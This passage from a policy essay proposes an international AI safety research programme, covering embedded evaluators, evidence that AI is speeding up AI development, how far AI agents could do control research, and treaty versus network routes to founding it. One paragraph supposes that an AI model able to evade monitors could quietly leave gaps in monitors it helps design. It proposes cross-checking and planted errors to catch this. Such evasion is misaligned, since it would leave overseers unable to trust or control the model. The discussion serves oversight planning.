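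Amodei compared his proposed embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors report to an authority that can order the bank to change. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is part of the organisation under review. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions.

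The programme should not become a regulator, because companies would then have a strong reason to hide things from its researchers. Each member could instead name an authority that would receive the full findings and have 60 days to publish a reply. The EU could do this most easily, since its AI Office belongs to the testing network and enforces the AI Act.

### How soon it must start

METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic makes a slow start look much more damaging. The estimate rests mainly on the company's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, according to Bot Mutiny, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its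 models are less tuned to such tests.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may differ.

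If progress continued at twice the old pace, a body that took five years to open would miss ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. That is more than six times as much as Anthropic made in the 19-month period METR used for comparison. Even at 1.4 times the old pace, the body would miss seven years' worth. Its founders also cannot rely on a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

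The programme should run its first experiment within a year of the founding agreement, as the testing network did. A body that opened in 2031 would be too late to help with the systems that prompted the calls of 2026. It could still be useful if governments had slowed development by then, or if progress had stalled, and it could also work on problems that outlast any one model.

### How far AI agents could do the research

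AI agents could make up some of the lost time. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2026 it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

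Agents can do much of the work in control research, such as building simulated sandboxes, running a monitor on thousands of escape attempts and analysing the results. People would still have to decide whether the test measures anything that matters. If agents did 80% of the work ten times as fast and people did the rest at their usual speed, a project would finish about 3.6 times as fast. If agents could do only half the work, it would finish about 1.8 times as fast.

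The companies have the same agents, or newer ones, and far more chips to run them on. The programme would therefore use agents to keep up with the companies, and would be unlikely to overtake them. It would need the best models both to study and to assist with the research, so losing access would deprive it of research subjects and assistants.

Using AI to design monitors also carries a risk peculiar to this field, because a model that can evade monitors could leave a gap that its human colleagues don't notice. Researchers could have models from different developers check each other's work, and plant deliberate errors to see whether the checkers find them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". For now the programme would need its 300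 people, but it should be free to change the mix of people and chips. For example, 150 people and 20,000 chips would cost about $498 million.

### Two routes

Governments could build the programme from existing networks or found a new body by treaty.

To grow the networks, governments would give the testing institutes a common research fund, either by enlarging the Alignment Project or by starting another like it. They would also negotiate access with each developer once, on behalf of all the institutes. Joint teams from several countries could then work inside companies, much as METR's staff do now. This could begin within a year because the people and most of the institutions already exist. But participation would remain voluntary, so a finance minister could end a contribution at the next budget, and a company could let its agreement lapse.

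A treaty could legally oblige every member, including under later governments, to contribute to the programme and give its researchers access to models developed on the member's territory. But CERN's convention took effect nearly five years after the first proposal, and ITER's agreement took 22 years. A treaty that includes the United States looks unattainable for now, because President Trump has rejected international governance of AI and a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

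Without the United States, the networks would lose most early access to the leading models. They could still fund theory, test monitors on open models and study closed models already on sale. The EU would have some leverage, because Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. A treaty body without the United States might have more money and chips, but it would have the same problem with access, since the treaty would bind only developers in member countries, such as Mistral in France. To study a frontier model of its own, it would have to build one, probably for about the price of the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory.

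China's absence would do less damage to the research, since the networks already work without it and can download many Chinese models. A treaty body with the United States but not China could have excellent access to most frontier models, but Beijing would have little reason to trust its findings. That distrust would matter most if governments wanted to agree on a slowdown. The networks or a treaty body could still publish work that rivals can share, such as methods for measuring how well a monitor performs.

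If both countries stayed out, the networks would have a clear advantage over a treaty body. The other nine members of the testing network could run the 2,000-chip version for an average of $18 million each, starting in 2027. A treaty body with the same nine members would do much the same research, but years later. Governments can also use the two routes in sequence. If the first agreements allow staff, money and access rights to pass to a successor, the researchers could keep working while diplomats negotiate a treaty.
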